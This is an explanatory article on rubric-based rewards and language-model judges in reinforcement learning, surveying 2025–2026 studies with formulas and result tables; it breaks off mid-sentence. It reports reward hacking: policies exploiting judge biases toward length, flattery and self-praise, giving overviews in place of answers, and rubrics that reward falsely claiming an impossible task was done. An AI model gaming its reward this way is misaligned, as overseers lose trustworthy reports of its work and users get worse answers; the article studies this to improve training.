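# How reliable are model-written rubrics and model judges as training rewards?

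## What is a rubric reward, and who writes and applies the rubric?

A rubric reward is a score that developers use to train a language model on tasks with no single correct answer, such as medical advice or writing. For each prompt, one language model writes a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. Another language model reads the answers from the model being trained and decides which criteria each answer meets. A formula turns those decisions into a score, usually between 0 and 1, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. Researchers began using the method widely in 2025 and now apply it to medicine, science, instruction following and long research reports. Often no person reads the individual rubrics or answers, so the quality of the reward depends heavily on how well the two models write and apply the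 rubrics.

### Where checkable answers run out

In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) writes several answers to a prompt, receives a score for each, and adjusts to score higher. For mathematics and code, a short program can supply the score by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits this kind of training with many of the recent gains in language models, partly because a strict rule is difficult to exploit. But Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checkers typically need problems with accessible ground-truth answers, which many useful questions lack.

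Even when a question asks for a number, a simple program can grade the answer wrongly. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company Scale AI, gives an example from its medical training set. A 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis (his blood is dangerously acidic), and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast carries its own risks. A program that searched for "150" would pass a lucky guess with no reasoning and fail a careful answer that gave a range. Other tasks, such as writing a condolence letter, have no fixed answer to search for.

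Before rubrics, developers had two ways round this. They could collect human comparisons of paired answers and train a reward model to predict them, but that takes many comparisons, and Gunjal and colleagues note that such models tend to rely on superficial features like length and formatting. Or they could ask a language model to mark each answer from 1 to 10, which takes little effort, but the model then has to work out what a good answer to that particular question would contain.

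A rubric spells that out. The one for the acidosis question has seven criteria. Applying the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents over four hours each have a weight of 5. Explaining why the first dose is only a partial correction has a weight of 4. Showing the steps of the calculation and using the patient's own data each have a weight of 3, and interpreting the base deficit has a weight of 2. The last criterion describes a fault, failing to mention the risks of overcorrection, and has a weight of −1. This is an instance-specific rubric because it belongs to one prompt rather than being shared by all prompts.

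### From the prompt to a number

The pipeline starts with the prompt and the rubric generator, the language model that writes the criteria. The generator's other inputs differ from paper to paper. Gunjal and colleagues gave it a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria; it wrote 7.5 on average. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, gave it answers of varying quality and asked for all the ways they could fail, each with an importance from 0 to 100. The generator in *MatrixReward* (2026) receives four ranked answers and writes only three to five criteria, under instructions not to reward length by itself. The generator can also be trained. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), it earns reward when its rubric ranks the report people preferred above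 the one they rejected. People can also write the rubrics themselves. The training run in *Autorubric* (2026) used prompts for which experts had written about seven criteria each.

In the simplest version, the generator does its work once, before training, and the rubrics stay fixed while the policy changes.

Next the policy writes a group of answers to the prompt (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), and the judge, a language model, decides which criteria each answer meets. Papers also call the judge the verifier, evaluator or grader. Its decision on one criterion for one answer is a verdict, usually met or not met, though the template in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also allows "part". The judge may assess one criterion per call or all of them together, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). With 16 answers and 7.5 criteria, judging each criterion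 separately takes 120 calls per prompt, compared with 16 for joint judging. Using a small judge reduces the cost. Judging cost about $12 over 50 training steps in the *Autorubric* run, which used a small policy and a few hundred prompts.

The verdicts then have to become one number. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula in its general form. Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, and let the verdict $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if not. The reward is

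$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The reward is the sum of the weights of the positive criteria that the answer meets and the absolute weights of the negative criteria that it avoids, divided by the sum of all absolute weights. Suppose an answer to the acidosis question applies the formula, recommends 150 milliequivalents, shows its steps and uses the patient's data, but doesn't mention overcorrection or interpret the base deficit. It scores 5 + 5 + 3 + 3 = 16 out of a possible 23, a reward of about 0.70. Omitting overcorrection loses 5 of those points, because the answer misses a positive criterion worth 4 and meets a negative criterion worth 1.

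Small choices in this formula can change the reward. Gunjal and colleagues phrased their negative criteria positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), which leaves the arithmetic the same as in the general formula, and replaced the generator's numbers with fixed weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. *CLR-voyance* (2026), on decision support for hospital patients, instead subtracts points for a fault, gives none for avoiding it, divides the total by the positive points alone, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. If a rubric has two positive criteria of weight 5 and one negative criterion of weight −5, a vague answer that meets neither positive criterion and commits no fault earns 0.33 under the general formula and 0 under the *CLR-voyance* rule.

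These are all examples of explicit aggregation, in which the judge gives separate verdicts that are then summed. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the prompt, the answer and the whole rubric and returns a single score. Gunjal and colleagues used a rating from 1 to 10, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This method requires no tuning of weights and gave them their best results overall; they describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle. However, nobody can trace a reward back to the criterion that produced it, which makes the judge's mistakes much harder to find. *MatrixReward* uses "implicit" differently, for a variant in which the judge still returns a verdict on every criterion, but in one call. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses implicit scoring as a baseline. Its own method drops the absolute score, and the judge instead reads several answers side by side with the rubric and picks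 a fixed number of winners.

### From the number to the policy update

Most of these papers train the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains an additional model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how good a score one should expect. GRPO does without it and compares the answers to one prompt with each other. Each answer gets an advantage, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

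$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer gets the same advantage, so padding is rewarded or penalized as much as the sentence that met a criterion. To keep the policy from changing too fast, training limits the size of each update and penalizes drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

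A small example shows the arithmetic, and later sections return to it. The rubric has five equally weighted criteria, and the policy has written four answers.

| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | +1.34 |
| B | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | +0.45 |
| C | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| D | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | −1.34 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so answer A gets 0.3 / 0.224 = 1.34. Training pushes A up strongly and B a little, and pushes C and D down by the same amounts.

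The advantages depend only on the relative differences between rewards. If all four answers had met three criteria, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. If the rewards had been 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47, the advantages would be exactly those in the table, although the answers would barely differ. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a known bias of dividing by the standard deviation, which gives large advantages to prompts with little variation in reward. With a rubric reward, a tiny gap between two answers can therefore produce a full-sized update, so a single wrong verdict can matter more than its share of the rubric suggests.

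Viswanathan and colleagues used direct preference optimization instead of GRPO. They sampled two answers per prompt, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item, and trained the policy to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

### How rubrics became rewards

Models were applying written criteria before rubrics were written for each prompt. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without human labels for harm. They wrote about ten principles to use for every prompt, had a model compare pairs of answers using a principle from the list, and trained a preference model on the comparisons to supply the reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes this kind of constitution and an instance-specific rubric as the same sort of object,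 except that the constitution is fixed before anyone has seen the prompt, while the rubric is adapted to it.

Prompt-specific rubrics came from evaluation. OpenAI published HealthBench in May 2025 to measure finished models. Physicians wrote a rubric for each of its 5,000 medical conversations, with about 48,000 criteria in total, and a language model applies them. Two papers in July 2025 then used model-written criteria in training. In one, Viswanathan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both to write checklists for 130,000 instructions and to judge responses against them, with small programs helping on items that code can check. Of the training methods they compared, theirs was the only one that improved a 7-billion-parameter model on all five of their benchmarks, with relative gains of about 5 to 7% on three of them.

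*Rubrics as Rewards* is the other, and it uses nearly the full pipeline described above. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts, and o3-mini wrote them for about 20,000 science prompts. The smaller GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and GRPO trained a 7-billion-parameter policy. The main comparison was with direct scoring, in which the same judge rates an answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Over direct scoring, the best rubric variant achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. (Scale Labs' *Rubrics as Rewards* page still has the first version's figure, up to 28% on a subset of HealthBench.) Instance-specific rubrics did better than four generic criteria shared by all prompts, including correctness and concision, and rubrics written from reference answers did better than rubrics written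 without them.

The HealthBench figure calls for some caution because GPT-4o-mini scored the answers in both training and testing. Physicians wrote the test criteria, which guards against a bad rubric, but the policy may still have learned to exploit the judge's habits. GPQA-Diamond largely avoids this problem because it has an answer key. The gain there is much smaller, but the two benchmarks measure such different things that this is only weak evidence that the policy exploited the judge. Using the same judge for training and testing remains common. *Rubricon* (2026), for example, does so when it trains a 9-billion-parameter model on rubrics from several generators and tests it on physicians' criteria for 500 held-out HealthBench prompts.

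### Where error gets in

A rubric reward is a proxy for the real quality of the answer, which nobody measures during training. Reward hacking happens when the policy raises the proxy without raising real quality, or while lowering it. Viswanathan and colleagues saw this early on, when their policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. They then gave every checklist a maximum-weight requirement that the response address the request directly.

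*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias term and random noise. The bias includes preferences for long answers, flattery, and answers that assert their own quality. Reward hacking occurs when training comes to optimize the bias instead of the true reward. *Rubric Dropout* similarly defines it as the policy learning to cater to the training judge's preferences. Both definitions focus on the judge, but the rubric can also be at fault. An unbiased judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still reward the wrong answer if the rubric has the wrong criteria.

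Mahmoud and colleagues therefore distinguish errors in the rubric from errors in the judge's verdict, and Shan and Shao likewise write that instance-specific methods depend on the reliability of both the generator and the judge. A rubric may require something false or irrelevant, weight a detail above the main point, or omit what matters most. The acidosis rubric, for instance, has no criterion that penalizes adding an invented drug interaction to an otherwise good answer. The judge can also apply a criterion wrongly. If it credits an answer with explaining the partial correction when the answer only states the dose, the result is a false positive worth 4 of the 23 points. Missing an explanation that is there is a false negative, and the answer loses the same 4 points.

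## How good are the rubrics that language models write?

Language models usually write sensible-looking rubrics but often leave out the requirement that separates the better answer from the worse one. In one test, seven models picked the better of two answers 56% of the time on average with their own rubrics and 83% of the time with human-written ones. The pairs of answers were unusually hard, so the gap is probably smaller on everyday prompts. On questions about scientific literature, experts even preferred rubrics from an automated pipeline to human-written ones.

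### What can be wrong with a rubric

Most of the examples below come from *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* by Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026). Working at the company Snorkel AI, they built a taxonomy of rubric failures from expert critiques of 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models.

| Error | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Missing criterion | The prompt asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, and the rubric checks only tone and grammar | An email with no subject line can get full marks |
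| Irrelevant criterion | A rubric for a haiku about winter asks for five academic citations | A good haiku loses points |
| Wrong fact | A rubric for the acidosis question requires 780 milliequivalents in the first four hours | The riskier dose earns the points |
| Reward for the wrong direction | The user asks for something impossible, and the rubric rewards a claim to have done it | An honest answer loses to a false one |
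| Duplicate criteria | "Clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "easy to understand" earn 5 points each | One quality counts three times |
| Needless strictness | A rubric for code that reads a data file demands one particular library | Equally good code fails |
| Wrong weight | In a decision memo, the correct filename earns 5 points and the right recommendation earns 1 | A memo with the wrong recommendation loses almost nothing |

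The memo rubric also gives 5 points for reporting a certain figure and 5 for clear headings. A memo that gets everything right except the decision therefore scores 15 out of 16.

Some criteria address the right qualities but are worded in ways that a judge cannot apply consistently. "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" leaves the judge to decide how much detail is sufficient. A single ten-point criterion for a "clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging" summary doesn't specify how to score one that is accurate but dull. "Totals are correct" doesn't help a judge check thirty invoices without the correct totals. When criteria like these cause a wrong verdict, it looks like the judge's mistake.

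### The same judges with three kinds of rubric

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how much generator errors matter by keeping the judge fixed and changing only the rubric. It uses 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human label for the better one. The pairs cover chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following and safety.

The researchers took the pairs from existing benchmarks and kept only those that were difficult in at least one of three ways. Some pairs had prompts with several requirements, including unstated ones. For example, an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon even if the user doesn't ask for that. In other pairs, the worse answer looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident. In a third group, the final answers alone weren't enough to judge which response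 was better, since a response could reach a correct conclusion through faulty steps.

Two annotators then independently wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer kept the criteria the annotators agreed on. Most of the resulting rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria.

Each judge compared the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge picked the answer that people preferred. Guessing would give 50%.

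| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from own to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

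Without a rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 does worse than a coin flip because in so many of the pairs the worse answer looks better. Its own rubric adds 19 points. The other six models gain only 2 to 7 points from their own rubrics, and another 22 to 28 when human rubrics replace them. Using a stronger model helps surprisingly little. Gemini-3-Pro is far more capable than GPT-4o-mini, yet replacing Gemini's rubrics with human ones still adds 22 points. Models stronger than any of these have since appeared and may write better rubrics, but the trend in the table gives only modest reason to expect it.

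The gap between human and model-written rubrics is widest on safety, which makes up 7% of the pairs. On these pairs, DeepSeek-v3.2 scores 33.8% without a rubric, 31.3% with its own and 95.0% with the human one. One prompt asks for a fetishistic description of a real singer's body. The human rubric requires a refusal, while a model-written one checks whether the answer supplies the details that the user asked for. A judge that applies the model-written rubric faithfully will prefer the answer that complies.

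The same thing happens with harmless prompts. One user asks for generic Java code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries and wants it "to handle all the cases". No short program can do that, so the human-written rubric requires the answer to say so, define which queries it supports, and implement those. The model-written rubric instead requires the code to handle all cases, to use libraries the user never mentioned, such as JSqlParser, and to follow a particular programming pattern. One answer offers a partial converter and claims that it handles everything. The other explains the problem and provides working code for a subset of queries. People preferred the second answer, but the judge with the model-written rubric chose the first because the second was incomplete.

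This one rubric omits a criterion, is needlessly strict and rewards the wrong direction. The omission is probably the most harmful flaw, because a criterion for honestly stating scope would have given the better answer at least some credit.

### More attempts do not find the missing criteria

Zhang and colleagues found almost no benefit from generating several rubrics and combining them, even though one rubric might contain what another lacks. Going from 4 sampled rubrics to 32 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini-3-Flash's stayed at around 57%. Asking the model to revise its rubric over successive rounds did no better. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 46.7% to 45.7%, and Gemini-3-Flash's rose from 58.0% to 58.6%, then fell to 58.2%.

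Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, well above its result with any full rubric it wrote itself, and 85.3% with eight. Repeated sampling helps when a model's errors vary between attempts, but here the model seems to make the same omission each time, perhaps because it reads the prompt the same way. If it takes "all the cases" literally once, it will probably do so in most of the 32 samples.

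### Why accuracy stops near 85%

Even with human rubrics, no judge scored much above 85%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to real ambiguity about which answer is better and to judges misapplying correct rubrics. A smaller test gives a rough idea of how much each cause contributes. Two people and a Gemini model each judged 100 of the pairs with human rubrics and with Gemini's.

| Who judged | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
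|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

People using human rubrics still got 8% of the pairs wrong, a rough estimate of the error from ambiguous labels, gaps in the rubrics and ordinary slips. Gemini's error rate with human rubrics was nine points higher, plausibly because it is a worse judge, though with only 100 pairs a difference that size is near the edge of what chance could produce. The rubric had a much larger and clearer effect. Switching to Gemini's rubric lowered accuracy by 31 points for people and 29 for Gemini, so even careful human judges could not make up for what the rubric lacked.

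The judge often made its mistakes at the final decision. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer lacked this but chose it anyway for its better explanation. In another, the rubric required both a real National Football League quarterback and a screenplay format. The judge counted criteria and chose the answer that met four out of five, although the quarterback in that answer was fictional.

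Zhang and colleagues class that second case as a judging error, but a reward formula that adds up equally weighted criteria would produce the same result. The error comes at least partly from a rubric format that cannot mark a criterion as non-negotiable. The rubric was also partly at fault on a question about drinking water. Both answers met every criterion, so the rubric could not separate them, and the judge made up an extra consideration.

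### Is a criterion wrong if no person wrote it?

Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated rubrics with the human rubrics criterion by criterion, because the accuracy gap doesn't show what is wrong with the generated ones. They tested five published methods of generating rubrics. Recall is the share of human criteria that also appear in the generated rubric.

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Recall of human criteria | Generated criteria that match no human one |
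|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

Longer rubrics tend to include more of the human criteria, but they also include many criteria that don't match any human one. An average OpenRubric rubric has about four criteria that match a human one and eleven that don't. CheckEval has the best recall, possibly because it starts from high-level criteria that people wrote.

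The paper calls the last column the "hallucination rate", which is too harsh. Two criteria match only if they test the same thing and would accept and reject essentially the same answers. A generated criterion therefore counts as a hallucination even if it is just somewhat broader than the human one, or is a sensible requirement that the annotators happened to leave out. The reviewer also kept the human rubrics short by removing anything non-essential. The matching is imperfect too, since the language model that did it agreed with human experts on 79% of a sample of 200.

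A separate analysis in the same paper suggests that most unmatched criteria are reasonable. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was for its prompt, on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. The average ratings were close, at 3.68 for the model and 3.83 for humans. The difference was clearer for criteria that were both strict and unnecessary, which made up 13.7% of the model-written criteria and 8.4% of the human ones.

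So the 54 to 76% in the table doesn't mean that most generated criteria are wrong. Low recall is the more serious finding. A list of fifteen reasonable criteria still fails if it omits the one that matters for the prompt, because the others then give points to both answers, or more points to the longer one. The test with human judges supports this reading, since it didn't depend on any matching procedure and the judges still fell to 61%.

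### How far the gap depends on the test

The scores also depend on which pairs are tested. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept pairs on which a judge that relies on appearance would fail, which lowers the scores both without a rubric and with generated ones. On an ordinary sample, the judges would score much higher without a rubric, so human rubrics could improve their scores less. On RewardBench, an older and easier benchmark, a judge built on the small model Qwen3-8B reaches 90.8% with rubrics that the untrained model wrote itself, so even perfect rubrics could add at most 9.2 points.

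The people who wrote the human rubrics probably had much the same idea of a good answer as those who labelled the pairs. For example, one question about savings over thirty years doesn't give an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate and penalizes one that assumes 3%, but many users would be happy with a calculation that stated its assumption. In such cases a model-written rubric may do worse because it follows a different convention, and this accounts for some of the measured gap.

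RubricBench also differs from training in that its judges choose between two answers, whereas a rubric reward usually gives each answer its own score. A 27-point loss on the benchmark therefore doesn't translate directly into a loss of reward accuracy in training. The hard pairs are still relevant, because a policy that learns which features raise its score will produce more answers that look good on a weak rubric. Difficult cases may then become common even if they were rare at the start.

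### When a rubric is worse than none

A poor rubric might do little harm if the judge could rely on its own assessment instead. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested this in *C2* with two small judges, built on Qwen3-8B and Tulu3-8B-SFT. They trained each judge, without rubrics, to predict which of two answers a preference dataset marks as better, then gave it rubrics written by the original model, which had not had this training. The test pairs came from the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the worse answer has the more attractive style.

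A single randomly chosen rubric made almost no difference on average. The Qwen judge went from 61.0% without a rubric to 62.4% with one, and the Tulu judge from 50.3% to 48.3%. But individual rubrics had large effects in both directions. The researchers sampled five rubrics per prompt, had GPT-5 rate each from 1 to 5, and kept 300 prompts that had both a good rubric (4 or 5) and a bad one (1 or 2). Good rubrics raised the Qwen judge to 74.7%, and bad ones lowered it to 49.3%. For the Tulu judge, the figures were 58.5% and 39.6%. Bad rubrics therefore often led judges to wrong answers in cases they would have gotten right without a rubric.

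As the share of bad rubrics in a mixture of good and bad ones rose from 10% to 90%, the Qwen judge's accuracy fell from about 73% to 52%, and the Tulu judge's fell from 53% to 39%.

Part of this drop comes from the test's design. GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one, so a rubric that favored the wrong answer was likely to get a low rating. The experiment shows that these judges follow the rubric even when they would do better to ignore it. It didn't measure how often bad rubrics occur in a real pipeline, or whether anyone could recognize them without knowing the right answer.

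The remedy in *C2* is to train the judge to reject misleading rubrics. This needs examples of both kinds, which the method gets from ordinary preference data. For each pair, it measures how strongly the untrained model favors the correct answer over the wrong one:

$$m = \log p(\text{correct}) - \log p(\text{wrong})$$

It measures this margin first without a rubric, giving $m_\emptyset$, and then with each of 16 generated rubrics, giving $m(r)$. A rubric counts as helpful if $m(r) > \max(0, m_\emptyset)$, so the judge must end up right and give the correct answer a higher probability than before. It counts as misleading if $m(r) < \min(0, m_\emptyset)$. Suppose the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 60% without a rubric, a margin of about 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 75% (a margin of 1.10) is helpful, and one that lowers it to 40% (−0.41) is misleading. One that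 lowers it to 55% is neither, because the judge is still right but less confident.

The most helpful and most misleading rubrics for each pair of answers then serve as training data. The generator learns to prefer the helpful rubric to the misleading one. The judge learns to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before it chooses between the answers. If it labels the rubric misleading, the system discards the rubric and runs the judge again without one.

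With this training, the Qwen judge's score fell only from 76% to 70% as the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, and the Tulu judge's fell from 51% to 46%. On all of RM-Bench, the Qwen judge scored 87.8%, compared with 81.3% for the version trained without rubrics. The rubric-checking judge and the trained generator both contributed, but neither accounted for most of the result. Across three benchmarks, replacing that judge with an ordinary one lowered the Qwen system's average score by 2.3 points, and leaving the generator untrained lowered it by 1.5.

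The weaker judge sometimes rejected good rubrics. When 90% of the rubrics were good, the Tulu judge did slightly better without the ability to discard them (53% compared with 51%). A judge choosing between two answers can still pick one after discarding a rubric, but a training pipeline must either skip the prompt or score the answer without a rubric, and scoring without one brings back the weaknesses that rubrics are meant to fix.

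### Can one spot a defective rubric in advance?

Discarding bad rubrics before training would take less work than teaching the judge to resist them. To test how well inspection reveals defects, Aich and colleagues took 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and programming tasks and made 720 damaged versions, each with one type of defect in a quarter, half or three quarters of its criteria. The defects included deleted criteria, duplicates, invented requirements, and criteria that rewarded a surface feature such as length.

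For every version they computed 17 measurements of the rubric's content. Several rest on a panel of five simulated experts, which are personas that GPT-5.5 adopts, such as a cardiologist and a paramedic for a task on emergency heart care. Each persona votes on whether a criterion is essential. If $n$ of $N$ personas say yes, the criterion's content validity ratio is

$$\mathrm{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

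It runs from −1 when nobody considers the criterion essential to 1 when everybody does. Four votes out of five give 0.6.

When half of a rubric's criteria were damaged, a simple statistical classifier correctly identified the type of planted defect in 75.0% of cases, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among the eight types. Claude Opus 4.8, which judged directly from the task and the rubric, was correct in 56.7%. It recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, so a pipeline that relied on it to filter rubrics would discard most of the good ones.

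The comparison favors the classifier, however, because it used the change in each measurement between the damaged rubric and its clean original, while Claude saw only one rubric and had the additional option of "none". A newly generated rubric has no clean original, and Aich and colleagues acknowledge that practical use would need general norms instead. Planted defects may also be easier to spot than natural ones, because whatever leads a model to omit a criterion is likely to keep it from noticing the omission later. The study didn't measure how any of the defects affects a judge's accuracy or a trained policy.

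The undamaged expert rubrics had problems too. In 10 of the 48 rubrics whose weights the researchers could compare with the simulated panel's votes, criteria that the panel considered less essential tended to have more weight. On average across the 60 tasks, an answer that failed only the lowest-weighted criterion the panel considered essential would still keep 95% of the score. The panel is a language model playing experts, so it may be wrong about what is essential and the actual experts right. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the weights in human rubrics are flawless.

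### Where generated rubrics hold up better

Some tasks give a rubric generator less room for error. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains models to act safely when they use software tools, for instance by asking for confirmation before deleting files. GPT-5.1 writes a rubric for each task by filling in templates: the model must call this tool, must not call that one, or must not put a password in this field. Programs check all but one type of criterion, and the researchers discard any rubric that refers to a tool setting that doesn't exist.

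One study scored the same behavior on 200 tasks with rubrics from three models and with versions that people had revised. Scores from GPT-5.1's rubrics were closest to those from the human-revised rubrics, differing by 0.115 on average. When GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics five times, the scores varied by an average of 0.120 between versions. So using the human-revised rubrics instead of GPT-5.1's changed the scores about as much as having GPT-5.1 write the rubrics again. If the revisers started from GPT-5.1's drafts, that would explain some of the closeness.

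The human-revised rubrics were generally stricter, which suggests that the models' criteria were too permissive or too vague. In GRPO, a rubric that scores every answer 0.1 too high leaves the advantages unchanged. Leniency matters if it raises some answers' scores more than others, and average differences don't show whether this happened.

*RUBAS* also compared weights that a model chose for each task with weights fixed in advance for four broad areas, such as tool use and helpfulness. Models trained with the fixed weights were 0.1 to 3.0 points safer than those trained with the model-chosen weights, and within about one point of them in usefulness. A wrong balance between broad areas thus seems to do little harm here, though this result doesn't show what happens when a single decisive criterion has the wrong weight.

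The most direct evidence in favor of generated rubrics comes from *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, Allen Institute for AI, 2026), which studied a benchmark for systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports. An automated pipeline creates the benchmark's rubrics by extracting candidate points from a pool of reports on the question and having Claude Opus 4 merge them. Five experts each chose five questions close to their field, ranked three reports per question, and then ranked three rubrics: the pipeline's, one that a language model had written from its own knowledge, and one that people had written for an earlier benchmark.

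Experts compared the rubrics themselves in pairs, judging coverage of important content, comprehensiveness and usefulness for the task they had just done. The pooled rubrics won 70% of their comparisons, the language model's own rubrics 40% and the human-written ones 28%. Nobody tested whether scores based on the pooled rubrics agreed with people better than scores based on the human-written ones. Two of the three standards concern coverage, which favors a rubric compiled from many reports. The experts had also just read reports like those the pipeline takes its points from, so those points may have seemed familiar.

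A separate part of the study did compare scores with human judgments, but only for the pooled rubrics. Experts rated how fully each report covered what they expected. The judge's coverage score agreed with them on which of two reports did better, or on a tie, in 58 to 60% of comparisons. The judge's overall score, which also counted citations and relevance, agreed with experts' preferences more often, at 65% on questions near their field. Experts are a noisy standard here, since two experts who ranked the same reports agreed on only 55% of pairs.

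The preference for pooled rubrics is compatible with the large gap in RubricBench because the tasks differ. A literature question has many relevant facts, and a pipeline that reads several reports will find more of them than one person writing from memory. Many RubricBench prompts depend on a single unstated requirement, such as admitting that the task is impossible, and a longer list of plausible points doesn't help if it omits that requirement. Source material also matters, because a generator that sees only the prompt has to supply both the facts and any unstated requirement itself. Rubrics that the model wrote from its own knowledge did much worse than the pooled ones, and Gunjal and colleagues got better training results from rubrics based on reference answers.

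## How accurately do language models judge against a correct rubric?

The best judges of 2026 are right about 90% of the time or slightly more on clearly worded criteria, which is close to the accuracy of careful people. Many judges fall below 80% when the material is long or needs expert knowledge. Some widely used models do little better than guessing on criteria that other judges disagree on. The studies behind these figures mostly keep the rubric fixed and check one verdict at a time, so they measure the judge's mistakes separately from flaws in the rubric.

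### How to score a judge

Accuracy alone can make a lenient judge look better than it is. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), investment bankers judged whether spreadsheets, presentations and other files made by AI agents met 2,464 criteria. The files met 66.3% of them, so a judge that always answered "met" would be 66.3% accurate but catch no failures.

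Balanced accuracy removes this advantage. It is the average of two success rates, one on criteria that the answer meets and one on criteria that it doesn't:

$$\mathrm{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

$TP$ and $TN$ count the correct verdicts of "met" and "not met", and $FP$ and $FN$ count the incorrect ones. A judge that always answers "met" is right on 100% of the met criteria and 0% of the unmet ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. Suppose answers meet 66 of 100 criteria, and a judge correctly marks 63 of those 66 as met but only 17 of the other 34 as not met. Its accuracy is 80%, but its balanced accuracy is 73%.

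Many tests of judges check only whether the judge prefers the better of two answers, which can hide a lot of wrong verdicts on individual criteria. In the earlier GRPO example, answer A meets four of five criteria and answer D meets one. If the judge wrongly rejects one criterion for A and wrongly credits one for D, the scores become three and two. The judge still prefers A and passes the test, although two of its ten verdicts were wrong. A false positive and a false negative on the same answer also cancel out if the two criteria have equal weight.

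### Criteria that judges dispute

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 single verdicts about whether an answer followed its instructions. The criteria came from existing benchmarks, and people had written or checked all of them. One criterion is whether a reply stays in character as a painfully shy eleven-year-old. Nine open models wrote the answers, so the failures are mistakes that models actually made.

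Labelling that many verdicts by hand would have been expensive, so the researchers had models produce the labels in stages:

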